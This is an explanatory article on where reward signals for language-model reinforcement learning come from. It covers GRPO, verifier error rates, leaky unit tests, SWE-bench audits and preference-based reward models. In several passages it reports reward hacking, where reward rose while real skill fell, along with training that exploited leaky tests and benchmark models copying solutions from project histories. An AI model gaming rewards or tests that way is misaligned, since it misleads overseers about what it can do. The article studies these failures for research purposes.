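# Checkable rewards and preference ratings: when human feedback can serve as a reward signal

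## Where a reward comes from and what makes it valid

In reinforcement learning, a system produces an output, the output receives a score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers of large language models use this method late in training, usually after the model has learned to predict text and imitate example answers. The model being trained is called the policy because it acts as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. Training does not encourage qualities that never affect the reward, so the source of the reward matters a great deal.

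Researchers used this method on video games and simulated robots before they applied it to language models. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of clips one or two seconds long, asked which was better, and fitted a model to the answers. That model then scored the agent's behaviour, so people had to judge less than 1% of it. Such a model, called a reward model, learns from preference ratings (a person's statement that one response is better than another, or a score for how good it is) and predicts a score for new responses. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to OpenAI's GPT-3, using rankings from hired labelers. The labelers preferred the outputs of a resulting model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the 175-billion-parameter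 original. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on an open recipe for this late stage of training, kept the training objective but replaced the reward model with a function that checks the answer and gives a reward of 10 if it is correct and 0 if not. The report named this "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek-AI, describes a first model, R1-Zero, that learned from rule-based rewards alone, without worked solutions written by people. R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

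### How a score changes the model

Suppose a model has to draft a short summary of medical evidence: what a few trials found about a drug, with figures and citations. Training begins by sampling several drafts from the policy for the same prompt, say four. Each draft contains ten figures, and a program computes the share of them that match the tables in the source papers. The next step is to subtract the group's mean from each score and divide by the group's standard deviation. The result is the draft's advantage:

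$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of draft $i$ and $G$ is the number of drafts in the group. With scores of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.22.

| Draft | Share of figures that match | Minus the mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | +0.3 | +1.34 |
| B | 0.6 | +0.1 | +0.45 |
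| C | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.45 |
| D | 0.2 | −0.3 | −1.34 |

The update raises the probability of A and B and lowers that of C and D, giving A three times as much weight as B. For each draft, training takes the ratio of its probability under the adjusted policy to its probability under the policy that wrote it, and multiplies that ratio by the draft's advantage. It then adjusts the model to increase the sum of these products. Clipping and a penalty keep the steps small. Clipping removes any further gain once the ratio has moved past a set limit. The penalty grows as the policy moves away from a reference copy of itself. It is called the KL penalty after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are.

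Shao and colleagues introduced this procedure in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) as group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The older standard method, proximal policy optimization, trains a second model, about the same size as the policy, to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which requires more sampling. *DeepSeek-R1* used 16 responses to each of 32 questions at every step, and *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per question. Researchers have since altered many details, and *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) sorts the variants into those that change the optimization and those that change the sampling.

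The update applies a draft's advantage to every word in it. If draft D opens with an excellent paragraph and then gets its figures wrong, the update makes the opening less likely too. Over many groups this should partly average out, since good openings also appear in drafts that score well, but a single score still doesn't separate a draft's good parts from its bad ones. Shao and colleagues also tried scoring each step of a mathematical solution separately, which worked better than one score at the end.

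A doctor could replace the program, reading the same four drafts for clarity and scoring them 8, 6, 4 and 2 out of ten. The mean is 5, the standard deviation is about 2.24, and the four advantages are the same as in the table. A stricter doctor who gives 4, 3, 2 and 1 produces the same advantages, although she thinks all four drafts are poor. The formula keeps only the relative spacing of the scores within the group, so the advantages don't show who or what produced the scores. If every draft in a group gets the same score, the model learns nothing from that group, because every advantage is zero. *RePO* (2025) notes that this happens mostly with prompts that are far too easy or far too hard for the model.

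Because the training update works the same way wherever a score comes from, developers can combine scores from different sources. In the final stage of training for *DeepSeek-R1*, rule-based checks scored the mathematics and coding prompts, reward models scored the general ones, and both kinds of score went into the same update. *DeepSeekMath* treats the reward function as a separate component of any training method, one that can be a "Rule" or a "Model", and warns that the algorithms fully "TRUST" whatever signal they receive. Its example is a set of mathematical solutions that well-trained annotators labelled step by step, in which about 20% of the labels were still wrong. The update cannot detect such errors, so any safeguard has to be part of how the score is produced.

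### Five sources of a score

The reward for the medical summary can come from at least five sources, which differ in how much judgment they require from the person or program doing the scoring.

A checkable reward is set by a procedure that gives the same result no matter who runs it. For example, a reward can depend on whether a citation appears in a bibliographic database, or on whether a figure matches one computed from the source table. The literature usually calls this a "verifiable reward". A verifier is the program or model that decides whether a response passes a stated check. For *DeepSeek-R1*, the verifiers compared the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known one, and ran code against test cases.

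Checking whether a source supports a claim is harder. A trial may have measured blood pressure while the sentence citing it is about strokes, so somebody has to read both and judge whether the trial supports the sentence. They need a standard for this, for instance that the claim must concern the same patients and outcome as the trial. Developers often write such a standard as a rubric, a list of weighted criteria, and have a judge model score the response on each one. A judge model is a language model that decides whether a response meets a criterion or which of two responses is better. In *RLBFF*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues try to bring ordinary human feedback closer to a rubric. They extract yes-or-no principles, such as whether the information is accurate, from written comments and train a reward model to predict whether a response satisfies each principle.

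Clarity is a matter of preference, so a cardiologist and a patient may rank the four drafts in opposite orders without either being wrong. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from his course on this stage of training, Lambert calls preferences "what we reach for when there is no right answer". A reward model turns such ratings into a score, usually with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. The ratings can also come from a language model. For the helpfulness reward in *DeepSeek-R1*, which was meant to capture human preferences, the developers had another of the company's language models make the comparisons and kept 66,000 of the resulting pairs.

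A user signal is a record of a user's reaction in a deployed product, such as a thumbs-up, a complaint, or an edit that the user keeps. A thumbs-up on a summary of news about a drug may mean that the summary was clear, that the news was good, or that the reader was in a hurry and liked how short it was, but the product records the same single bit in each case.

A single draft can receive scores from several of these sources at once. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) describes rewards with separate components for correctness, sufficient citation and declining to answer when appropriate. A medical editor who reads the whole draft and accepts it is instead using editorial judgement. This is an expert's overall decision that work is good enough, made without a procedure that others could repeat to reach the same result. She may have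 accepted the draft because of the citations, the figures, the prose or all of them, and we can't tell which from her acceptance alone.

### Reliability and validity

The reliability of a score is easy to confuse with its validity. Reliability is how closely repeated or independent judgements of the same response agree, while validity is how well the score measures what it is meant to measure.

The validity of a score depends on what it is used to measure, so agreement between runs can't establish it. Suppose a developer wants to reward summaries whose claims have support, and scores each summary by the share of its citations that exist. This score is perfectly reliable because the program returns the same number on every run and every machine. But a summary that claims a drug halves the risk of stroke, and cites a real trial that found no effect on stroke, gets full marks because the trial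 exists. The score is close to worthless as a measure of support, although it is a good measure of whether the model invents references.

An unreliable score, one that changes from judge to judge, cannot track any property closely, though the average of many such scores sometimes can.

### Four questions for any signal

Before training a model on a reward signal, developers need to know what property the signal represents, whether another judge would give the same score, how often the signal is wrong, and whether it still tracks that property once a model is trained to increase it.

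A reward signal often measures a narrower property than its name suggests. Ouyang and colleagues described their ratings as the preferences of a specific group, mostly their labelers and researchers, and did not claim to have captured "human values" more broadly. A rating also depends on what the rater saw. Lambert explains in *Preference Data* that the chosen answer is often only better than the alternatives shown, not correct in any absolute sense, so a medical summary can be preferred and still be wrong. Even a reward that can be computed exactly may stand for a preference. To stop its model mixing English and Chinese, DeepSeek-AI rewarded the share of words in the target language within the model's written reasoning. Anyone can recompute that share, but it stood for readability, which is a preference, and the developers accepted slightly worse coding results to make the reasoning more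 readable.

How repeatable a judgment is depends on the judge. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, however different the two clips are. For its helpfulness data, DeepSeek-AI gave each pair of responses to the judge model four times in randomly assigned positions, averaged the verdicts, and kept only pairs with a clear gap. This removes much of the noise, but it mostly ensures that one model agrees with itself, and a clinician might still disagree with all four verdicts.

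The false positive rate is the share of bad responses that a verifier or rater accepts, and the false negative rate is the share of good responses that it rejects. Estimating either requires calibration, which means comparing the scores with trusted reference labels to learn what a given score implies. For the medical summary, pharmacologists might check a sample of drafts by hand. For a pure preference such as clarity, the reference can only be what some stated audience prefers. An error on one draft also changes the advantages of the others in its group. Suppose drafts A and B are good, C and D are bad, and the reward is 1 or 0. Correct scoring gives advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. If the verifier wrongly rejects B, perhaps because the draft has "12.0%" where the table has "12%", the advantages become +1.73 for A and −0.58 for each of the others. Training then pushes B down as hard as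 C and D, and pushes C and D down less than it should.

A test before training cannot answer the last question. Reward hacking means raising the reward without improving the property that the reward stands for. *DeepSeek-R1* reports a case in which the reward from its helpfulness reward model kept rising while results on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, got worse. The developers therefore used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps. The decline is weaker evidence of reward hacking than it looks, because a helpfulness score isn't designed to measure contest programming, and some of the decline could be an ordinary trade-off between skills. Even so, the developers regard reinforcement learning at scale as an open problem for tasks such as writing, where a dependable reward is hard to build.

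Checkable rewards have this problem too. In the *Tulu 3* experiments, weakening the penalty on drift let the policy move further from its starting point, and its average benchmark score usually fell as it did so. The figure check in the medical example rewards the share of figures that match, so a draft that correctly quotes one number and leaves out every other result scores 1.0. No draft in the original group did that, so calibrating on those drafts would not have revealed the flaw. The policy's drafts change as it trains, and the error rates can change with them. Christiano and colleagues dealt with this by collecting new comparisons throughout training, which they found kept the agent from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward.

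## Rewards from a verifier, and how verifiers err

The four main kinds of verifier differ in what they compare and in what a pass proves.

| Verifier | What goes in | What it compares | What a pass proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer match | A final answer and a stored answer | The two answers, in a common form | The final answer equals the stored one |
| Unit tests | A program, test inputs and expected outputs | The program's outputs with the expected ones | The program works on those inputs |
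| Proof checker | A theorem and its proof in a formal language | Each step with the rules of the logic | The theorem, as written, follows from the axioms |
| Model with a reference answer | A question, a response and a reference answer | The meaning of the response with that of the reference | The model judged the two equivalent |

In all four cases, a pass proves only that the response met the conditions somebody specified. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical answer checker for mathematics. It finds the last expression the model put in a box, reads it as a number or fraction, and tests whether it equals the stored answer. The checker ignores the reasoning, so a solution with two errors that cancel out earns the full reward. If the stored answer is wrong, only responses that give the same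 wrong answer earn a reward.

A program can pass its unit tests and still fail on inputs they don't cover. Suppose a task asks for the largest number in a list. A program that starts with zero as its maximum passes any test whose list contains a positive number, but it returns zero for a list of negative numbers. MBPP, a set of short Python exercises that developers use for training, has an average of 3.1 tests per task (Zhang, 2026, *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*), so a gap like this is easy to miss.

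A proof checker such as Lean comes closest to certainty, because it accepts no proof with a missing or invalid step. But somebody has to translate the theorem into the formal language, and the checker can't verify that the translation is faithful. In Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0. If the translator overlooks this, the formal statement can be a different and much easier theorem. If the translated assumptions contradict each other, any conclusion follows from them.

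### Matching against a reference answer

Many correct answers have no fixed form. A reference answer in medicine might read "reduced blood flow to the heart muscle" while the response has "myocardial ischaemia", and no simple rule would match the two. Su, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, gave this comparison to a language model. It receives the question, the reference answer and the last line of the response, and has to output 1 for a match or 0 otherwise. The reward can be that output, or a "soft" score computed from the probabilities that the model assigns to the two outputs:

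$$r = \frac{P(1)}{P(0) + P(1)}$$

If the model gives "1" a probability of 0.6 and "0" a probability of 0.2, the soft reward is 0.75.

Su and colleagues took college exam questions from 48 subjects, removed the multiple-choice options, and trained a model with seven billion parameters to answer them. Before training, the model got 15.0% of the test questions right. After training, it got 24.2% right when the reward was exact matching, 27.3% when it was a pass-or-fail verdict from a comparison model of the same size, and 31.2% when it was the soft score.

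To check whether such verdicts are reliable, Su and colleagues compared those of a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, with those of GPT-4o and, for 500 responses, those of human annotators. Agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa above 0.81 (kappa corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when two judges always agree). However, the larger model also produced the labels that trained the smaller comparison model, and it graded the test answers. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning what this one model accepts. Results on outside benchmarks also suggest this. In the runs tested on those benchmarks, the soft score beat exact matching by 3.7 points on the exam questions, but by only 1.0 point on five outside mathematics benchmarks and 2.3 points on three general ones.

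A model that compares answers also has weaknesses that a rule does not. For example, stock phrases, such as an opening promise to solve the problem step by step, can bias its verdict.

### A model of random errors

How much damage do a verifier's mistakes do? Cai and colleagues start from a simple model of them. Let $R^*$ be the reward that a perfect verifier would give, 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, and let $\tilde R$ be the reward that the real verifier gives. With a false positive rate of $r_0$ and a false negative rate of $r_1$, a correct response passes with probability $1 - r_1$ and a wrong one with probability $r_0$. Since $R^*$ is always 1 or 0, one formula covers both cases:

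$$E[\tilde R \mid R^*] = (1 - r_1)R^* + r_0(1 - R^*) = (1 - r_0 - r_1)R^* + r_0$$

With $r_0 = 0.10$ and $r_1 = 0.20$, a correct response earns 0.8 on average instead of 1, and a wrong one earns 0.1 instead of 0. The errors therefore shrink the gap between them from 1 to 0.7.

A developer who knows both rates can undo this on average by solving the formula for the true reward:

$$\hat R = \frac{\tilde R - r_0}{1 - r_0 - r_1}$$

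A pass now counts as 0.9/0.7, or 1.29, and a fail as −0.1/0.7, or −0.14. A correct response gets 1.29 in 80% of cases and −0.14 in the other 20%, which averages to 1. A wrong response gets 1.29 in 10% of cases and −0.14 in 90%, which averages to 0. Each corrected reward still differs from the true reward of 1 or 0, but the average over many responses of the same kind matches it.

If a verifier rejects 20% of correct attempts and passes 10% of wrong ones, most of the attempts it passes can still be wrong. Suppose that only 5% of the policy's attempts at a hard problem are correct. Out of 1,000 attempts, 50 are correct, and 40 of those pass. Of the 950 wrong attempts, 95 pass. Only 40 of the 135 passes, or about 30%, are therefore correct.

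Training on these rewards still moves the policy in the right direction on average. The mean reward over all 1,000 attempts is 0.135. Correct attempts average 0.8 and wrong attempts average 0.1, so the expected update raises the probability of correct responses and lowers that of wrong ones. This update is 70% as large as it would be with a perfect verifier. The 95 wrong attempts that pass get an upward push, but the total downward push on the 855 that fail is larger.

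When the verifier is poor, dividing by $1 - r_0 - r_1$ makes the corrected rewards large. If both error rates are 0.45, the rewards are 5.5 and −4.5, and the updates vary widely from one batch to the next. Cai and colleagues therefore propose a second method, the forward correction, which needs only the false negative rate. It multiplies each response's contribution to the update by $r_1$ if the response passed and by $r_1 - 1$ if it failed. With a false negative rate of 0.2 and a false positive rate of 0.1, the weights are 0.2 and −0.8. They average to zero for a correct response (0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8) and to −0.7 for a wrong one. On average, training then only lowers the probability of wrong responses, and correct ones become more likely because the probabilities have to add up to one.

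### Why group normalisation cancels the correction

GRPO keeps only the relative spacing of the rewards within a group, so a correction has no effect if it shifts and scales every reward equally. Suppose one of four drafts passes, giving raw rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is 0.43, so the advantages are 1.73 for the pass and −0.58 for each fail. Subtracting 0.1 from every reward and dividing by 0.7 gives corrected rewards of 1.29, −0.14, −0.14 and −0.14. These have a mean of 0.21 and a standard deviation of 0.62, and the advantages are again 1.73 and −0.58. The subtraction shifts the mean as much as it shifts each reward, and the division scales the standard deviation as much as it scales each reward's distance from the mean.

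Cai and colleagues avoid this by using a fixed or slowly changing scale instead of dividing by the group's own standard deviation. For the forward correction, they also don't subtract the group's mean. They tested both corrections on four models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, training them on mathematics problems while flipping verdicts at random with $r_0 = 0.1$ and $r_1 = 0.2$. On average across six benchmarks, both corrections beat uncorrected training and came close to training with perfect verdicts.

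Why the corrections helped so much is unclear. Even with uncorrected errors, the expected update points in the right direction, and adding the same constant to every reward makes no difference on average. The correction does restore the reward's strength relative to the KL penalty, and the constant can matter in small batches or when clipping is active. But the corrected runs also used a different normalisation from standard GRPO. If the uncorrected runs kept the standard version, some of the gain may come from the different normalisation.

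### When training goes backwards

Statisticians call the factor $1 - r_0 - r_1$ Youden's J. It equals the share of correct responses that pass minus the share of wrong responses that pass. J is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for a coin toss, and negative if wrong responses pass more often than correct ones.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out what J does to a policy trained with GRPO. Let $p$ be the probability that the policy answers a given prompt wrongly. In the simplest version of their model, $p$ changes over training time as follows:

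$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma(p)$ is the standard deviation of the noisy reward. As long as the policy gives both right and wrong answers, everything on the right apart from J and the minus sign is positive. So if J is above zero, wrong answers become rarer until they vanish. If J is below zero, they take over, and if J is exactly zero, nothing changes on average. In this model, verifier errors change the eventual outcome only if they change the sign of J. Otherwise they affect only the speed of learning, and a verifier with a J of 0.5 needs roughly twice as many training steps as a perfect one.

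Rad and colleagues tested this by training a three-billion-parameter model on 10,239 Python programming problems. They ran the unit tests, flipped the verdicts at chosen rates, and trained for 1,410 steps without a KL penalty. They did five runs for each setting. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems on the first attempt.

| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Solved after training | Change in points |
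|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16% | −12.6 |

The change of direction at a J of zero is clear. At a J of −0.1 the verifier is only slightly worse than chance, yet training on it destroyed almost all of the model's ability to solve these problems. The claim that any positive J leads to the same final accuracy has weaker support. Every run with a positive J improved, but the noisy runs were still behind the clean one when training stopped after two passes through the data. Rad and colleagues leave open what accuracy the runs would have reached with more training.

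The two settings with a J of 0.3 also gave different results, and false positives did more harm than false negatives. Rad and colleagues link this to how fast errors die out late in training, but by their own late-stage formula, errors should die out faster with false positives only, the setting that did worse. The early stage explains the result better. When 87% of attempts are wrong, $\sigma(p)$ is about 0.19 with false negatives only and about 0.44 with false positives only. Because the formula divides by $\sigma(p)$, learning starts more than twice as fast with false negatives only. In that setting, passes are rare and always correct, so each one stands out from its group. With a false positive rate of 0.7, most attempts in a group pass even when all of them are wrong.

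When J is negative, a KL penalty limits the damage by keeping the policy near its starting point. It can prevent a complete collapse, but the policy still ends up worse than it began.

### Errors that depend on what the response contains

So far the errors have been random, with every wrong response equally likely to pass. Real verifiers tend to make the same mistake on the same kind of response, and this changes the result even when the average error rates stay the same.

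In the earlier example of 1,000 attempts, 50 were correct and 95 of the 950 wrong ones passed. Suppose now that all 95 come from a group of 100 attempts that share one mistake, such as the search that starts from zero. The false positive rate is still 10% and J is still 0.7, but attempts with this mistake pass 95% of the time, while correct ones pass 80% of the time. Training therefore reinforces the mistake more strongly than the right answer. As the mistake spreads, it makes up a larger share of the wrong attempts, and the false positive rate climbs from 10% towards 95%. Once that rate exceeds 80%, J is negative, although a developer who measured it before training would have found 0.7.

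In Cai and colleagues' analysis, the expected update includes an extra term, the covariance between the verifier's errors and the features of the response that the update makes more or less likely. This covariance is zero when the errors are random. When it isn't zero, no correction based on average error rates removes it.

Cai and colleagues also ran an experiment with errors of this type. The false positive rate was 20%, and the false negative rate was 5% for answers in a standard format and 45% for answers in a risky one, such as a decimal or an answer without its box. Whether a verdict flipped depended partly on the text of the response, so identical responses to the same problem always got the same verdict. J stayed between 0.35 and 0.75, so the model should still have improved according to the theory of Rad and colleagues, but its average score fell from 20.3% to 17.6% after training.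 With the forward correction, the score rose to 31.9%, even though the correction assumes a single error rate.

Errors tied to content may not fully explain that decline. Another of the models, trained on noisy rewards without correction, dropped from 60.7% to 50.0% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, which suggests that these uncorrected runs were fragile in general. Other researchers have separated random from systematic errors more cleanly. Zhang, Plesner and colleagues (2026) flipped up to 15% of verdicts at random, drawing new flips in every pass through the data, and saw little damage. Egashira and colleagues (2026) planted systematic false positives in arithmetic tasks, and training stalled or collapsed depending on the pattern of the errors, not their overall rate.

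### Training on a leaky test suite

Those researchers injected the errors themselves, whereas Zhang studied the errors already present in an existing test suite. Zhang preregistered the main comparison, fixing the analysis and the criterion for success before collecting the data. Two copies of a programming model with 1.5 billion parameters were trained on the same 250 MBPP tasks for 400 steps, with five runs each. One copy's reward came from the original tests, about three per task. The other's came from MBPP+, a larger set of automatically generated tests, about 105 per task. Zhang calls the original suite leaky because wrong programs can pass it. Zhang then used MBPP+ to score both copies on 292 tasks that neither had trained on.

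The leaky tests did little measurable harm. The copy trained on the larger suite finished 0.20 percentage points ahead, and the statistical upper bound on the gap was 0.75 points, below the limit of 1.5 that Zhang had set in advance. But both copies gained only about two points from training, so a loss of 0.75 would still be more than a third of the gain.

During training, the copy with the leaky tests collected 8.37 points more reward than the other, but almost none of this showed up as ability on new tasks. A developer who watched only the training reward would have overestimated the model's progress. To trace the extra reward, Zhang had the model write 16 programs for each task before training, and recorded what share of those that passed the original tests failed the larger suite. On the 77 tasks where this check found a leak, 45.9% of the passes during training were false positives,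 compared with 2.1% on the other tasks. The check needs no training run, so a developer could use it to find and repair weak tests before training.

A "false positive" in these figures is a program that passes the original tests but fails the larger suite, which is also sometimes wrong. Zhang used written rules to examine all 2,821 such programs that had earned a reward and found that 47.57% were actually wrong, with an uncertainty range from 36.4% to 60.5%. The estimate started at 68.84% and fell as the rules became more careful. In most of the other cases, the added tests were at fault because they rejected correct code, used inputs that the task didn't allow, or accepted only one of several conventions. Relying on the larger suite alone would have roughly doubled the count of wrong programs.

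About half of the leaked reward went to real bugs, but their share of the rewarded programs stayed flat throughout training. Zhang attributes this to how GRPO compares responses within a group. If a group contains both correct programs and wrong ones that pass, all of them earn the same reward, so the update doesn't favour the wrong ones. The update reinforces bugs alone only when every passing program in the group is wrong, which happened in 11.9% of the groups with at least one pass. The wrong programs were also varied. On the task that leaked most persistently, all 55 confirmed bugs were different programs, and untrained models already produced the same wrong outputs. Training seems to have rewarded mistakes the model was already making, without teaching it to look for new ones.

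Two other small models gave similar results. Neither showed a rise in false positives over 800 steps, although for one of them the test was too weak to rule out a moderate rise. These results are good evidence about small models, short programs and short training runs, but much weaker evidence about a large model that trains for longer and samples enough programs to find a shortcut that passes every time.

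### Correct answers that fail

Rule-based checkers for mathematics mostly err by rejecting correct answers. For example, a strict comparison rejects 12/36 when the stored answer is 1/3, even though the two are equal. Xu and colleagues (2025), cited by Cai and colleagues, found that over 38% of the responses a rule-based checker had rejected in a mathematics training set were correct.

This figure is the share of rejections that were mistaken. It can differ widely from the false negative rate, which is the share of correct answers that the checker rejects. Suppose a checker accepts 20 answers out of 100, all of them correct, and rejects 80, of which 38%, or about 30, are correct. It has then rejected about 30 of about 50 correct answers, a false negative rate of about 60%.

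A second verifier can recover some of these answers by rechecking rejections. In the version that Cai and colleagues tested, each rejected answer has a 10% chance of going to TinyV, a small language model that Xu and colleagues built for this purpose. The results also give a running estimate of the false negative rate, which the forward correction can use. Suppose the rule-based checker accepts 400 answers and rejects 800, and TinyV overturns 16 of the roughly 80 rejections it rechecks. Since only a tenth of the rejections were rechecked, the estimate is 160 wrongly rejected answers in total, and the false negative rate is 160 out of 560, or about 29%. This assumes that TinyV is right and that every answer the checker accepted is correct.

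The table gives the average share of problems that each model solved at the first attempt, over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Rule-based checker | Language model as judge | Checker with appeals | Appeals and forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 31.6 | 27.0 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 50.8 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 15.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
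| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 41.1 | 29.6 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

Appeals alone did worse than the plain checker for three of the four models, probably because TinyV also accepts some wrong answers, so appeals replace some false negatives with false positives. The poor results with a language model as the only judge fit this explanation. Adding the forward correction gave the best average for all four models, although part of that may again come from the change in normalisation. But when the models had eight attempts at each problem, the plain checker did slightly better for two of them.

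Software tests can also reject correct work, even after people have screened the tests. SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real software projects, gives a model the code and a description of a problem, then runs tests on the model's fix. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented a subset of 500 problems that people had validated, but the company abandoned it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of 138 of these problems, chosen because the company's o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and 59.4% of the problems had serious faults in the tests or the description. This percentage doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because the audit covered only problems that o3 found hard, but the faulty problems it found make up about 16% of the 500.

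In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow and required details that the description never mentioned. One test tries to import a function called "get_annotation" and crashes if the solution uses a different name. Another 18.8% had tests that were too wide. In OpenAI's example from SymPy, a mathematics library, the original fix dealt with three separate problems and the tests cover all three, but the description mentions only one.

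OpenAI had recommended the newer SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, which has 731 public tasks according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. OpenAI withdrew that recommendation after a later audit, and its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. A separate audit of the full set, in the forum post *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, found 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable, in some cases because the tests require the exact class names of the original fix. Even the lower estimate is high for a test that researchers use to compare leading models. Some passes were also suspect. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after it found models copying solutions from the projects' histories.

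These audits concern evaluation, but the same faults would do harm in a reward. If a test requires a function name that the task description doesn't give, usually every attempt in the group fails and the model learns nothing from the task. Occasionally, an attempt may use the right name because the original fix was in the model's earlier training data. Only that attempt then gets a positive advantage, so training reinforces recall over problem-solving.

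### What happens to properties that nobody checks

Even a verifier that makes no errors checks only part of what people want from a response. A bug fix can pass every test and still rewrite half the file in a style the project's maintainers would reject. If a small, tidy fix and a sprawling one both pass, they get the same advantage. If sprawling fixes pass slightly more often, training pushes the model towards them.

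A pass-or-fail reward also doesn't measure variety among correct methods. In the model of Rad and colleagues, correct methods compete with each other even when the verifier makes no errors. A method grows if its share of the correct answers is larger than the sum of the squared shares. With two methods at 60% and 40%, that sum is 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52, so the more common method grows and the other shrinks, until only one remains. This result assumes very small training steps and no KL penalty, so a real policy may keep more than one method, though the pressure toward the most common one is still there.

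Developers can add a check for some neglected properties, such as the number of lines a fix changes. Other properties are hard to specify, so researchers have proposed learning a reward signal for them from human work. Zhang mentions one proposal that supplements the checkable reward with a discriminator, a second model trained to distinguish human-written outputs from the policy's. The policy gets extra reward for outputs that the discriminator can't distinguish from human ones. The two models are trained together, so when the policy finds a shortcut to making its outputs look human-written, the discriminator can learn to detect it. In bug fixing, this approach produced fixes that worked about as often as those from training on tests alone and changed less code. But outputs that resemble human work can still be bad, because people write clumsy code and make confident false claims, and a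 discriminator that learns from their work isn't trained to penalize either.

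## How preference ratings are turned into a reward

When no program can check a property, developers usually ask people to compare responses, then train a reward model on their choices. Each comparison is stored as a prompt, two responses, and a label marking one response as chosen and the other as rejected. If a doctor reads drafts A and B of the medical summary and finds A clearer, the record holds the request, both drafts, and the label "A".

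Raters often indicate how much better one response is than the other. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a five-point scale that runs from "A much better" to "B much better" with a tie in the middle, and an eight-point scale that doesn't allow ties. Developers have often reduced these ratings to a binary label for training, so a doctor who finds A slightly clearer and one who finds B unreadable produce the same label. Lambert also advises collecting comparisons on responses from the model being trained or a closely related one, because different models write differently.

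### From choices to scores

A reward model is usually a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number, the score, in place of the next word. The Bradley-Terry model turns the scores of two responses to the same prompt into a probability:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores, and $A \succ B$ means a rater prefers A. The right-hand side is the logistic function of the score difference. Equal scores give a 50% chance that the rater prefers A. A difference of 1 gives 1/(1 + 0.368), or 73%, a difference of 2 gives 88%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%.

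Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. For each record, it lowers this loss:

$$L = -\log P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected})$$

Suppose the reward model scores A one point above B, which means it gives A a 0.73 probability of being chosen. The loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31, if the rater chooses A, and −log 0.27, or 1.31, if the rater chooses B. Each vote pushes on the gap between the scores by the probability the model gave to the opposite choice, so a vote for A widens the gap with a push of 0.27 and a vote for B narrows it with a push of 0.73. If 73 out of 100 raters choose A, the pushes cancel at a gap of 1, because 73 × 0.27 = 27 × 0.73. Most pairs get far fewer ratings, so the reward model has to infer the gap from similar pairs.

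### From scores to a policy

The trained reward model can score any new draft, and its score enters the training update like any other reward. How strongly the policy reacts depends on the KL penalty. In a simple version of the objective, training maximises the expected score minus $1/\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference policy $\pi_0$. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, use the exact solution to this problem:

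$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta\, r(x, y)}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is a response, and a larger $\beta$ means a weaker penalty. Suppose the reference policy writes drafts A and B equally often and A scores one point higher. With a $\beta$ of 1, the new policy writes A in 73% of the cases where it writes one of the two. With a $\beta$ of 3, it writes A in 95%. A weak penalty can therefore make the policy choose one draft almost every time, even when raters only moderately prefer it.

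Developers can also use best-of-$n$ sampling, where they leave the policy unchanged, sample $n$ responses and return the one with the highest score. Other methods, such as direct preference optimization (DPO), skip the separate reward model. These methods often treat the language model's own probabilities as an implicit reward (*Preference learning in shades of gray*, 2026).

### What a score leaves out

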